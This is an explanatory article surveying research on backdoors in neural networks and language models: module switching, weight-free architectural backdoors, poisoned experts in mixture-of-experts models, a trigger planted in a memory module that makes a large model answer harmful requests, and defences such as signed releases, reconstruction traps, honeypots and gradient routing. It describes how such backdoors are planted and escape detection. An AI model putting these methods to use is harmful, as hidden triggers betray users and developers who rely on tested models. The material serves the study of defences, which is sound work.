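In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) merge two fine-tuned models by taking some weight matrices from one and the rest from the other, instead of averaging them. They expect this to separate parts that must be together for a backdoor to work.

Their argument starts with a two-layer network that has no non-linear step, so its output for input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. Fine-tuning changes the two matrices by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, and the result is

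$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1)\approx \underbrace{W_2W_1}_{S}+\underbrace{W_2\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2W_1}_{B}.$$

$S$ is what the network already knew, and $B$ is what fine-tuning added, including the backdoor. (The product $\Delta W_2\Delta W_1$ is missing because it was much smaller than the other terms in the researchers' tests.)

Suppose models $i$ and $j$ have different backdoors. Averaging their weights keeps all of both at half strength, $\tfrac12(B^i+B^j)$. Taking the first layer from $i$ and the second from $j$ gives

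$$B^{ij}=W_2\Delta W_1^i+\Delta W_2^jW_1,$$

which is one part of each backdoor at full strength.

To compare the two methods, let $a=W_2(\Delta W_1^i-\Delta W_1^j)x$ and $b=(\Delta W_2^i-\Delta W_2^j)W_1x$. The averaged model's output is $\tfrac12\|a+b\|$ away from each original model's output, for a total distance of $\|a+b\|$. The switched model's output is $\|b\|$ away from model $i$'s and $\|a\|$ away from model $j$'s, for a total of $\|a\|+\|b\|$. Since $\|a+b\|\le\|a\|+\|b\|$, switching moves the output at least as far in total from those of the two backdoored models as averaging does.

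The proof is sound but doesn't show that the switched model is safe. $B$ also contains anything useful the models learned in fine-tuning, and an output can be far from both originals and still be wrong. The dropped product may matter too, because it represents the case in which a change in the first layer detects the trigger and a change in the second layer acts on it. Switching seems best suited to breaking this kind of backdoor.

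The experiments are therefore more informative. A large RoBERTa language model has 24 layers with six matrices each, or 144 places to fill. The researchers used a search program to pick a source model for each place while avoiding putting matrices from the same source next to each other. The defender then chose among the resulting models using 20 to 50 clean examples per class. The table shows attack success after the researchers combined two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Where both models were backdoored, the figure is the average for the two triggers.

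| Models combined | Weight averaging (%) | Module switching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger and clean model | 39.3 | 12.2 |
| Rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers | 31.9 | 22.0 |
| Rare-word and sentence-structure triggers | 46.4 | 34.1 |
| Rare-word and synonym triggers | 62.2 | 40.4 |

Before the backdoored models were combined, attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. Switching cut these rates sharply in every case and left accuracy at about 96%. It worked best when one of the models was clean. Even then, some of the backdoor seems to have remained, since the rare-word trigger succeeded only 4.1% of the time on a clean model alone. With the synonym trigger, the attack still worked 40% of the time, which would be unacceptable in an important system.

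Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which matrices the defender will use and poisons only those. The defender can respond by running the search again. Three searches with different random seeds agreed on only 10 of the 144 places, and the alternative arrangements still weakened the attack. The defender therefore has to keep the chosen arrangement secret.

Switching also beat averaging when the source models contained the same backdoor. By the formula above, switching would achieve nothing if fine-tuning had changed both models identically, because then $B^{ij}=B^i$. Presumably it helped because models that learn the same trigger in separate training runs store that trigger in somewhat different places.

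A backdoor that depends on several matrices working together is likely to lose some of them when matrices are switched. But if one matrix is enough, the backdoor survives in any combination that includes it. Switching is therefore most useful against backdoors spread across several matrices, while deleting a part works best against concentrated ones.

### Backdoors that contain no weights

Retraining and recombination both work on a model's weights. A model also has an architecture, the code that specifies which operations it performs and how they are connected. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed that the architecture can contain its own backdoor.

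Researchers gave an image classifier an extra connection from the input image to a late layer. The connection passed through operations that responded strongly to a small checkerboard pattern and only weakly to anything else. These operations had no adjustable weights, so training couldn't change them. When the pattern appeared, the operations sent such large numbers to the late layer that the classifier could no longer recognise the image.

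The researchers then simulated a cautious user who downloads the model, discards every weight and retrains it from scratch on a different dataset. Retraining completely removed two backdoors that other methods had planted in the weights, but the architectural one remained. In a model retrained on photographs of celebrities, the checkerboard reduced accuracy to random guessing, and in one example the model identified everybody as Will Smith.

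The backdoor consistently failed when the detector took its input from an intermediate layer instead of the image itself. Each new training run arranges the intermediate signals differently, so a fixed detector no longer finds its pattern there. The input image is the only interface that retraining doesn't change. Similarly, in the speech pipeline, newly trained components no longer responded to the poisoned encoder's output as the attacker intended.

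The original design slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images and couldn't make the model give a particular wrong answer without an obvious change to the output layer. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed most of these limits. They built twelve types of architectural backdoor into an image classifier. All twelve worked on 100% of triggered images without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones, and half needed nine lines of code or fewer.

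They also explain why retraining can't remove a well-made backdoor of this kind. When the detector finds the trigger, it replaces the network's output with a fixed value, whatever the weights are. Triggered images in the training data have no effect on the weights, because changing the weights wouldn't change the output.

Inspecting the weights is useless too. The researchers trained the classifier with and without the backdoor from the same random starting point, and the resulting weights were identical to the last bit. Reading the code is more promising, but in a user study, machine-learning developers identified the backdoor as suspicious only 37% of the time. (Language models did better.)

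An architectural backdoor should usually be easy to remove once found, because deleting the extra operations leaves a normal network with its weights intact. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Langford and colleagues also recommend checking where the code came from.

Clean source code doesn't rule out a backdoor, however. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that the tools that convert a trained model into the form in which it runs can add a hidden branch. A developer therefore needs to check the converted model as well.

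It is unclear how common such backdoors are outside research. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of models on the public hub Hugging Face and flagged problems in 51,700 models. Some of the problems were branches that looked like architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that any of them could be triggered.

A backdoor may also affect users other than the one who sends the trigger. Companies that run language models often process several users' requests together in a batch, and each user's computation is supposed to stay separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes architectures that break this separation, so an attacker's request can steer the answer another user in the same batch receives.

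## Do routed experts and memory modules contain a poisoned part?

A speech encoder or a merged model uses all its weights, including any poisoned ones, on every input. An expert in a mixture of experts processes only the tokens the router sends it. Memory modules, a newer kind of component, look up stored values for particular sequences of words and adjust how much of each value enters the residual stream. In both designs, a poisoned part may have little or no influence on the output for most inputs, so both look promising for containment.

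### How a router weighs its experts

The experts in a layer are usually MLPs, and the router scores them for each token. If $h$ is the vector that arrives, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(h)_i$ is the weight that the router gives that expert, the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_i G(h)_i\,E_i(h).$$

The router keeps only the highest scores, often the top two, and turns them into weights that add up to 1. All other experts get a weight of zero and don't run. The next layer's router then makes a separate selection.

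Suppose a layer has four experts, one of them poisoned, and uses two per token. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number. A positive number pushes the model towards answering a dangerous request, and a negative one pushes it towards refusing. The three clean experts output −1 and the poisoned one outputs +2. The router gives the best clean expert a score of 2 and the next best 0.5, and each expert's weight is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

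| Router's score for the poisoned expert | Its weight | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | +1.19 |

In the first row, the router completely blocks the poisoned expert's influence on the output. In the second, the honest expert outweighs the poisoned one, and in the third, the poisoned expert controls the output. The shift happens when the poisoned expert's weight reaches one third.

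An attacker therefore has two ways to win. One is to raise the expert's score, and the other is to make its output stronger. With an output of +4 instead of +2, the poisoned expert would prevail even in the second row. (An adversarial perturbation of the input could also change the scores, without anyone altering the model.)

### A missing expert and a broken one

Accidental failures are a useful first test of containment. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a study of recovery from hardware failures, measured the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek V3 with between 1/64 and half of its experts disabled. Accuracy hardly changed when up to 1/32 of them were disabled.

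A faulty expert that keeps running can do far more damage. In one experiment in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), flipping one bit of one number in a single expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The bit was part of the number's exponent, which sets its size, and flipping it made the number no longer finite.

In the answer the researchers examined most closely, the router sent only 4.14% of tokens to the damaged expert, and none of the first several generated tokens. The answer was still gibberish from the start. The expert had processed part of the prompt, and attention heads presumably carried the damage from there to later tokens.

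Dilution cannot help with a fault like this, because infinity multiplied by any positive weight is still infinity. The researchers chose that bit deliberately, but a random flip can be nearly as destructive. In another test, flipping one random exponent bit in the model's early layers, not necessarily in an expert, reduced accuracy to 6%. A developer could catch such faults by checking outputs for impossible values, but that check would miss a poisoned expert whose outputs are all of ordinary size.

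Accuracy also doesn't measure everything that might be lost when an expert is missing. Safety behaviour can depend on a few experts. In *SAFEx* (2025), disabling 12 of a Qwen model's 6,144 experts cut its refusal rate by 22%. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) also found experts with a strong influence on safety.

This behaviour seems to be more concentrated in some designs than in others. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) found that no fixed set of experts dominated in Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that having so few experts forced each one to diversify, whereas models with 32 or 64 smaller experts per layer showed more specialisation.

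### One poisoned expert among four

Some developers save money by building a mixture-of-experts model from models that other people have already fine-tuned. They install each model's MLPs as experts and train only the new routers. *MoEvil* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if one of the downloaded models is poisoned.

They fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for mathematics, coding, common-sense reasoning and medicine, and poisoned the mathematics model. They did the same with a Qwen model of similar size. The hypothetical attacker publishes the poisoned model but has no access to the mixture and doesn't know what kind of router it will have. The poisoned expert answers dangerous requests that it should refuse, without needing a trigger. The harmfulness score is the percentage of 520 such requests that produced an answer a separate classifier labelled harmful.

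The researchers compared three ways of poisoning the expert. The first trained it to prefer harmful answers to safe ones, and the second trained it to imitate harmful answers. The third was their own attack, MoEvil, which they designed to take the router into account.

| Poisoning method | Llama expert alone | Llama mixture | Qwen expert alone | Qwen mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
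| Preference training | 96.73 | 0.77 | 98.46 | 6.15 |
| Imitation | 96.15 | 51.92 | 98.08 | 35.19 |
| MoEvil | 96.54 | 79.42 | 98.27 | 64.04 |

All three methods produced an expert that was almost completely unsafe by itself. The mixture neutralised the expert from the first method in Llama but only about halved the harm from the second method's expert. So an expert's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to its behaviour in a mixture.

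The score depended heavily on the router, so 0.77 can't be taken as typical of mixtures of experts. The next table gives the results for the Llama mixture with four routers.

| Router | Preference training | Imitation | MoEvil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts per token | 0.77 | 51.92 | 79.42 |
| Two per token, with no pressure to use all experts equally | 21.92 | 38.27 | 65.00 |
| One expert per token, drawn at random by weight | 25.96 | 3.46 | 32.88 |
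| All four experts, weighted | 13.85 | 17.12 | 64.04 |

With one expert per token, the ranking of the two simple methods reverses. A developer who tested preference training with the first router and then switched to one that needs less compute would have gone from almost no harmful answers to one in four. The random router gave the best protection against MoEvil, probably because its training made it choose the experts almost equally often, which leaves an attacker less to influence. It reduced capability only slightly, but a third of the dangerous requests still got a harmful answer.

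MoEvil uses both of the attacker's options from the numerical example. It strengthens the expert's harmful output, and it makes the vectors at the start of a harmful answer resemble those of the expert's subject. A router that has learned to send mathematics to the mathematics expert then sends the harmful answer there too. The attacker does not change the router, which works as its developer intended. The poisoned expert does not have to control the whole answer, because a language model that has begun to comply with a harmful request usually continues.

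Adding honest experts diluted the attack slowly. MoEvil still scored 54.62 with six experts instead of four, whereas preference training's score dropped below 20 once the researchers added one honest expert. Dilution therefore works unevenly against attackers who ignore the router and poorly against one who plans for it.

### Defending the mixture

A developer who assembles a mixture from separate models can test each part alone. Any of the poisoned experts in this study would have failed a simple test with dangerous requests, since each scored above 96 by itself. Testing only the finished mixture would have missed the preference-trained expert, which could become dangerous again after a change of router. Kim and colleagues point out that rejecting every unsafe model would exclude many of the most capable fine-tuned models on public sites, which are unsafe even though nobody poisoned them.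 An attacker could also hide the behaviour behind a trigger so that the expert passes the test.

Kim and colleagues tried using the attack's method as a defense. They trained the coding expert to attract dangerous requests, as the poisoned expert did, but to give safe answers. This cut MoEvil's score from 79.42 to 29.81, and imitation's from 51.92 to 0.58. The test favored the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same set of dangerous requests as the attacker.

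Further safety training that adjusted only the finished mixture's routers worked well against one poisoned expert but largely failed against two or more. A router can learn to avoid a bad expert but cannot repair it, and it has fewer good experts to choose from as the number of bad ones grows. Training some of the expert layers as well greatly reduced the harm from two or three poisoned experts, but required adjusting about 3,500 times as many parameters.

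### Backdoors in rarely used experts

An attacker who controls the whole model can plan the routing more precisely. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who downloads a complete mixture-of-experts model, alters it with full access to its weights, and publishes the result as an improved version. In one layer, the attacker picks two experts that the target task seldom uses, finds a trigger that the existing router sends to them, and fine-tunes the model to misbehave when the trigger appears.

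In tests on three models, with a backdoor in 1% of the fine-tuning examples, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on five of the six tasks and 62–93% of the time on the sixth, classifying emotions in tweets. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to that of models fine-tuned without the backdoor.

Their analysis includes a bound that generalises the numerical example. Suppose the fine-tuning changes the output of each altered expert by at most $\Gamma$, and the router gives the altered experts a total weight of $m$. If the layer's input and the routing stay the same, the change in the layer's output satisfies

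$$\|\Delta y\|\le\Gamma m.$$

In the second row of the example, poisoning changed the expert's output by 3, from −1 to +2. The expert's weight was 0.27, so the layer's output changed by 0.81, from −1 to −0.19. An expert with zero weight has no direct effect, however badly someone has tampered with it. But the bound applies to only one layer, and a small change in that layer's output may cause a large change in later layers.

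In two of the three models, the altered experts supplied only 3–4% of the active experts' combined output on triggered prompts, yet the backdoor nearly always worked. These figures are averages over all the tokens in a prompt, so the altered experts probably supplied a larger share at the trigger.

To test whether the backdoor depended on the two experts, the researchers gave each model 200 triggered inputs. The attack succeeded on 196 to 199 of them. When the researchers restored the two experts' original weights, or set their outputs to zero, the attack succeeded on none. Doing the same to two other experts made no difference.

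The backdoor cannot work without those two experts, but they don't contain all of it. The fine-tuning also added small adapters to the attention heads, and forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the attacker's response. The altered experts apparently had to receive a vector that already contained some sign of the trigger.

A defender who doesn't know which experts to silence could remove all those that ordinary prompts seldom use. This stopped the attack completely in both models tested, but it badly hurt performance. In OLMoE, one of the two, a score for summarising conversations fell from 31.6 to 5.9, and accuracy in classifying products fell from 52% to 24%. An expert that is rarely used for one task may be essential to another. One OLMoE expert ranked 55th of 64 in use on general instructions but first on summarising conversations.

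Keeping the rarely used experts' weights but sending their tokens to other experts did less damage. In OLMoE, attack success fell to 0.5% and accuracy on products fell to 47%. In Mixtral, which has far fewer experts, the attack still worked 18% of the time, and accuracy on products fell from 75% to 56%.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSwitch, an attack that assumes more control. The attacker can change the training data, fine-tune the model and observe its gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the model's error. During the final training, the attack restricts triggered inputs to a chosen group of experts, while ordinary inputs can go to any expert. With half of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on 90–100% of triggered inputs in classification tasks and 53–100% in text generation. It sometimes did noticeable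 damage, such as reducing one model's accuracy on ordinary news articles from 89% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues retested BadSwitch with each model's own router doing all the routing, and its average success rate was between 0% and 16%. They had to adapt the attack to different models, which may account for some of the drop. Their explanation is that the ordinary router doesn't reliably send triggered inputs to the experts that learned the backdoor. If that is right, the router gives real protection to anyone who runs the downloaded weights with standard software, because the poisoned experts are present but seldom active.

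### A backdoor with every changed weight in one module

The attention adapters in BadMoE make it hard to say how much of the backdoor was in the experts. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested confinement more cleanly by changing only a gated memory module.

Engram, a design from the AI company DeepSeek, stores learned values in large tables. At each position in the text, the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model looks up. If $e$ is the vector assembled from those rows and $h$ is the current state of the residual stream, the module computes

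$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_k e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad v=\alpha\,W_o e.$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The gate $\alpha$ is therefore large only when the retrieved content fits the context. The model adds $v$ to the residual stream, together with a blend of $v$ from nearby positions. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_o$ are among the parameters that connect the table to the rest of the model, which the researchers call fusion parameters.

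The first experiment used a small model with 14.2 million parameters and a memory module in each of its four layers. The model had to sort sequences of 64 tokens into five classes, and the first token alone determined the right answer. The attack was meant to make the model choose one particular class when a trigger, a run of six tokens, appeared elsewhere in the sequence.

The attack changed 72 rows of the tables and all 270,336 fusion parameters, together about 2% of the model. A comparison of every stored number confirmed that nothing else had changed. The backdoored model chose the attacker's class for 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of the same inputs without it. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%.

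The researchers then interfered with one step of the memory at a time, leaving the trigger in the input. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Intervention | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60 |
| Look up the rows that the same input would use without the trigger | 0.13 |
| Restore the original contents of the tables | 0.15 |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32 |
| Restore the memory's original output around the trigger | 0.08 |
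| Restore the original gate calculation, keep the altered content | 95.07 |
| Keep the altered gate calculation, restore the original content | 8.90 |

The first four interventions each stop the backdoor almost completely, so it has no route to the output other than the one they block. The last two show that the gates did not learn to recognise the trigger. The lookup detects it automatically, because a given sequence of tokens always retrieves the same rows. The altered fusion parameters turn those rows into a harmful signal, which the gates let through much as they would any other. The gates therefore give no protection in normal use, even though shutting them by hand closes off the memory.

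Once the backdoor signal enters the residual stream, layers that the attack did not modify carry it to the output. Restoring the first memory module's output around the trigger cut the attack's success rate to 0.12%, but doing the same in any later layer left it above 94%. The fault was stored in a small, exactly known set of weights, but its effect passed through the whole model.

Changing fewer rows also helped the attacker. When the researchers let the attack change about 39,000 rows instead of 72, it worked no better, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 89.3%. Every ordinary input they checked used some of the 39,000 rows, but only 42% used any of the 72. The separation that keeps a module from disturbing the rest of the model also makes tampering harder to notice.

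### The same attack on a 176-billion-parameter model

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026, has a similar memory module near its first layer, with a table of about 51 billion parameters. Fogel and colleagues left the table alone and changed only the 32.8 million fusion parameters, which make up 0.019% of the model. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that were all worded to get around its safety training.

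| Condition | HarmBench (%) | AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and the researchers trained a separate backdoor for each. They counted only answers that contained harmful content, excluding those that agreed to help but offered nothing usable. The tests were small, with 115 and 50 requests, so the triggered rates could be off by about ten points. A second trigger on HarmBench reached 67.0%, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular phrase.

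Like the bank's tampered adapter, this module sits near the bottom of the model and changes whole answers. The attack was less reliable than in the small model, but the small model only had to choose among five classes.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Without the trigger, the altered model was no more likely than the original to comply with harmful requests, and it answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. In the small model, the first five of the six tokens set off the backdoor 80% of the time, but the first four did so 12% of the time, and the full trigger in reverse order almost never worked.

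Once somebody suspects the module and has a clean copy of it, the backdoor is easy to remove, and with more certainty than most other backdoors. The rest of the model is unchanged, so putting back the original fusion parameters restores the original model exactly.

Without a clean copy, the defender's best option is to shut the memory off by closing its gates. The researchers tested this only in the small model, and only at the position of the trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally know. Closing the gates everywhere should also stop this backdoor, since nothing outside the module has changed, but the model would lose whatever useful knowledge the memory supplies. Nobody has measured that loss in Qwen.

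Replacing only the table would be a mistake. In the small model, a version of the attack that left every row of the table unchanged still succeeded 90.3% of the time, and the Qwen attack did not change the table either.

### Checking that a module is the one its maker published

If a backdoor is this hard to find by testing, checking whether anyone has altered the files may be easier. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a function $H$ that turns a file $A$ of any size into a short digest $d=H(A)$. Changing a single bit changes the digest, so a user can recompute it and compare it with the published one. But as *Modelstamp* (2026) explains, a matching digest does not prove where a file came from. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published digest can make them match.

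Fogel and colleagues therefore propose that the publisher sign a list of digests covering every file of the model, including any memory module distributed separately. Before loading the model, a program checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or changed. The list also ties each separate memory module to a specific version of the model. In a test on the full Qwen model, the program accepted the original, rejected the altered copy, and identified the six groups of weights the attack had changed.

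Separate modules need this protection more than most files do. A company may guard its main model closely but keep the memory tables in cheaper storage that many programs can write to, because it expects to update them often. An attacker who can't alter the main model might still be able to alter the tables.

Signature checks have to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on the templates and settings that surround a model, which developers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. Signing and verifying the whole release would have prevented the attack.

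According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using an open standard, but someone still has to verify them manually when a server downloads them.

A signature shows only that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. It doesn't help if someone has compromised the publisher's signing system or alters the model in memory after the check. It also doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the maker of a poisoned mathematics expert could give it a valid signature and every copy would pass the check.

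Comparing a suspect model with a trusted earlier version has a similar limit, because it can show which experts changed most but not whether the changes are malicious. Wang and colleagues ranked the experts in a backdoored Mixtral model by how much their weights had changed, and the ranking identified both altered experts. But fine-tuning the same experts without a backdoor changed their weights by about as much.

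## Can training trap a backdoor in a part that can be removed?

The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues planted in a memory module was easy to remove because every weight they had changed was in that module. A defender who trains a model can try to confine any backdoor learned from the training data to a part of the network chosen in advance, then replace or delete that part after training. If this works, the defender doesn't have to search the finished network for backdoored neurons.

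### A trap at the end of an image classifier

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to trap backdoors in a replaceable part of an image classifier in *Trap and Replace*. They assumed the defender has to train on images from untrusted sources but also has a small set of clean ones. They divided the network into a stem, which turns an image into a list of features, and a small classification head, which turns the features into a label. For CIFAR-10, the stem had 11 layers and the head had three.

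To keep the backdoor out of the stem, the researchers attached another head that has to redraw the original image from the stem's features. All three parts train together on the poisoned data, and training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}(x)+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(x)=\|\hat x-x\|_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x).$$

The classification loss $\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}$ is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label in the training data. In the reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$, $x$ is the original image and $\hat x$ is the redrawn one. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so it discourages speckled drawings. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 10 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1.

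Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify cars with a trigger as aeroplanes. If the stem gave these cars the features of aeroplanes, it would lose the details needed to reconstruct the images. It therefore has to keep encoding each one as a car with a trigger, which leaves the head to learn the link between the trigger and the wrong label. In a plot of the stem's features, triggered cars lay among the aeroplanes after ordinary training but among the other cars after training with reconstruction.

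The defender then discards the redrawing head, resets the classification head to random values, and freezes the stem. The defender trains the new head on the clean images alone, using only $\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}$. None of these images pairs the trigger with the attacker's label, so nothing in this training teaches the head to connect them.

The researchers tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with triggers that included small patches, watermarks and faint noise. Each attack poisoned a tenth of the training images, and the defender had 2,500 clean images. The average attack success rate fell from 98.0% to 4.8%, and the final rates for individual attacks ranged from 0.02% to 12.7%. The best existing defence in the comparison averaged 9.8%.

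The defence reduced average accuracy on ordinary images from 88.5% to 82.9%. Accuracy fell about as much when nobody had poisoned the data (89.8% to 83.9%), so a developer who used the defence as a precaution would lose accuracy whether or not there was an attack.

The next table shows attack success rates (%) when the researchers left out one half of the method. In the last two columns, the attacker added a trigger to images but left their labels correct.

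| Method | Faint noise | Watermark | Gradual shading | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the head, no reconstruction | 100.0 | 51.9 | 27.0 | 45.8 |
| Reconstruction, keep the old head | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 92.5 |
| Both | 0.7 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

The first row shows that ordinary training can put a backdoor in different parts of the model. Replacing the head removed most of the backdoor triggered by shading but had no effect on the faint-noise backdoor, so the stem must have learned that one. Only the reconstruction task made the backdoor's location predictable enough for replacing the head to work in all four cases.

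The size of the head matters too. When the head was a single layer, four attacks each succeeded at least 96% of the time, because the head was too small to hold the backdoor. With a five-layer head, attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 73% and 77%, because 2,500 images are too few to train that many layers well.

An attacker who knows about the trap would try to put the backdoor in the stem. Wang and colleagues tested this with an older attack that targets a network's hidden layers. When it targeted the layers before the twelfth, it succeeded 90.6% of the time against head replacement alone and 4.6% of the time against the full defence. This is encouraging, but the attack's designers built it to survive transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), not to defeat a reconstruction loss. An attack designed against this defence would be a stronger test.

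The method also requires the poisoned training data, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### A honeypot for language models

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy meant to be attacked. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used one to protect language models during fine-tuning, without needing clean data.

They first examined where a model can recognise a trigger. They froze a RoBERTa model and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, using film reviews of which 5% were poisoned. With the output of the lowest layers, the classifier quickly learned to give triggered reviews the attacker's label, but it did much worse on ordinary reviews. Earlier research offers an explanation, which is that lower layers mainly represent words and phrases, while meaning emerges higher up. Spotting the nonsense word "bb" takes much less than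 working out whether a critic liked a film. (The French trigger in Gaperon also left its first traces low in the network.)

The honeypot is a small classifier attached to the first layer. If $p_y$ is the probability it gives to an example's label, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla\mathcal L_{\text{GCE}}=p_y^{\,q}\,\nabla(-\log p_y).$$

In the second equation, each example has the same effect on training as it would with the usual loss, multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. The researchers set $q$ to 0.5, so an example whose label already has a probability of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one at 0.04 gets a weight of 0.2. This weighting makes the honeypot concentrate on examples it already fits well, which in the first layer are mostly the poisoned ones.

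The main model uses the honeypot's success as a warning. For each example, the training program computes

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{honeypot's loss on }x}{\text{main model's recent average loss}},$$

using the usual loss $-\log p_y$ for both. If $W(x)$ is below 0.1, the main model ignores the example. Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.5. A triggered review to which the honeypot gives the attacker's label with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, so $W$ is 0.02 and the main model skips it. An ordinary review that the honeypot gets right with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51, so $W$ is about 1 and the main model learns from it.

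The honeypot trains for one pass through the data before this weighting begins, and the defender deletes it at the end. Most of the protection comes from the weighting, which keeps the main model from learning from the examples that teach the backdoor. The honeypot therefore works more as a filter for those examples than as a compartment that holds the backdoor.

The table shows attack success on film reviews with a RoBERTa model.

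| Trigger | No defence (%) | Best earlier defence (%) | Honeypot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 100.0 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 52.2 | 7.7 |
| Biblical style | 100.0 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Sentence structure | 100.0 | 59.1 | 22.9 |

Average accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.2%, about one percentage point lower than without the defence. Since the protected model misjudges roughly 7% of ordinary reviews, the first two triggers had almost no effect beyond its usual mistakes. The other two attacks rewrite the whole review, which may make it harder to classify even for a model with no backdoor. Still, some of the backdoor probably survived.

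Tang and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn. The attackers poisoned fewer examples, kept the correct labels on half of the triggered examples, or used only parts of the trigger during training. The attacks succeeded 7.6% to 18.3% of the time with one of these methods, and 24.9% of the time with all three.

All these triggers leave traces in wording, grammar or style. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as a review defending an unpopular character, might not be recognisable from the first layer. The honeypot also became less effective when the researchers attached it to layers 4 to 6, where poisoned and ordinary examples are harder to tell apart.

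### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

Both traps rely on a backdoor being easier to learn than the real task. Gradient routing relies on labels instead. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the developer decide which parts of a network each training example can change.

Training normally works backwards from the error at the output to find out how each unit in the network contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a chosen number $\alpha$ on each connection:

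$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a unit, and the sum runs over the units $u$ that $v$ feeds into. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training, and an $\alpha$ of 0 blocks learning along that connection. The $\alpha$ values can differ between examples, and they affect only what the network learns from each example, not how it computes its answer.

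To remove a topic, the researchers used three steps called Expand, Route, Ablate. In one experiment, they added extra neurons to a small language model and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, they reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons, so that most of the learning happened in the extra ones. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

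When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering them out of the data before training was the most reliable method. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, but the model got worse at other stories.

### Absorption

Missing labels do less harm than one might expect because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples create features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

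In a toy model of the effect, a network has to output 1, and its output is $a+b$, where $a$ comes from the core and $b$ from a removable module. Training on unlabelled examples increases both at the same rate until the sum is 1.

| Before the unlabelled examples | Core's final share $a$ |
|---|---|
| No removable module | 1.00 |
| Module has learned nothing relevant ($b=0$) | 0.50 |
| Module has learned most of it from labelled examples ($b=0.9$) | 0.05 |

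Deleting the module in the last case removes 95% of the behaviour, even though the training program had no label showing where to put the unlabelled examples.

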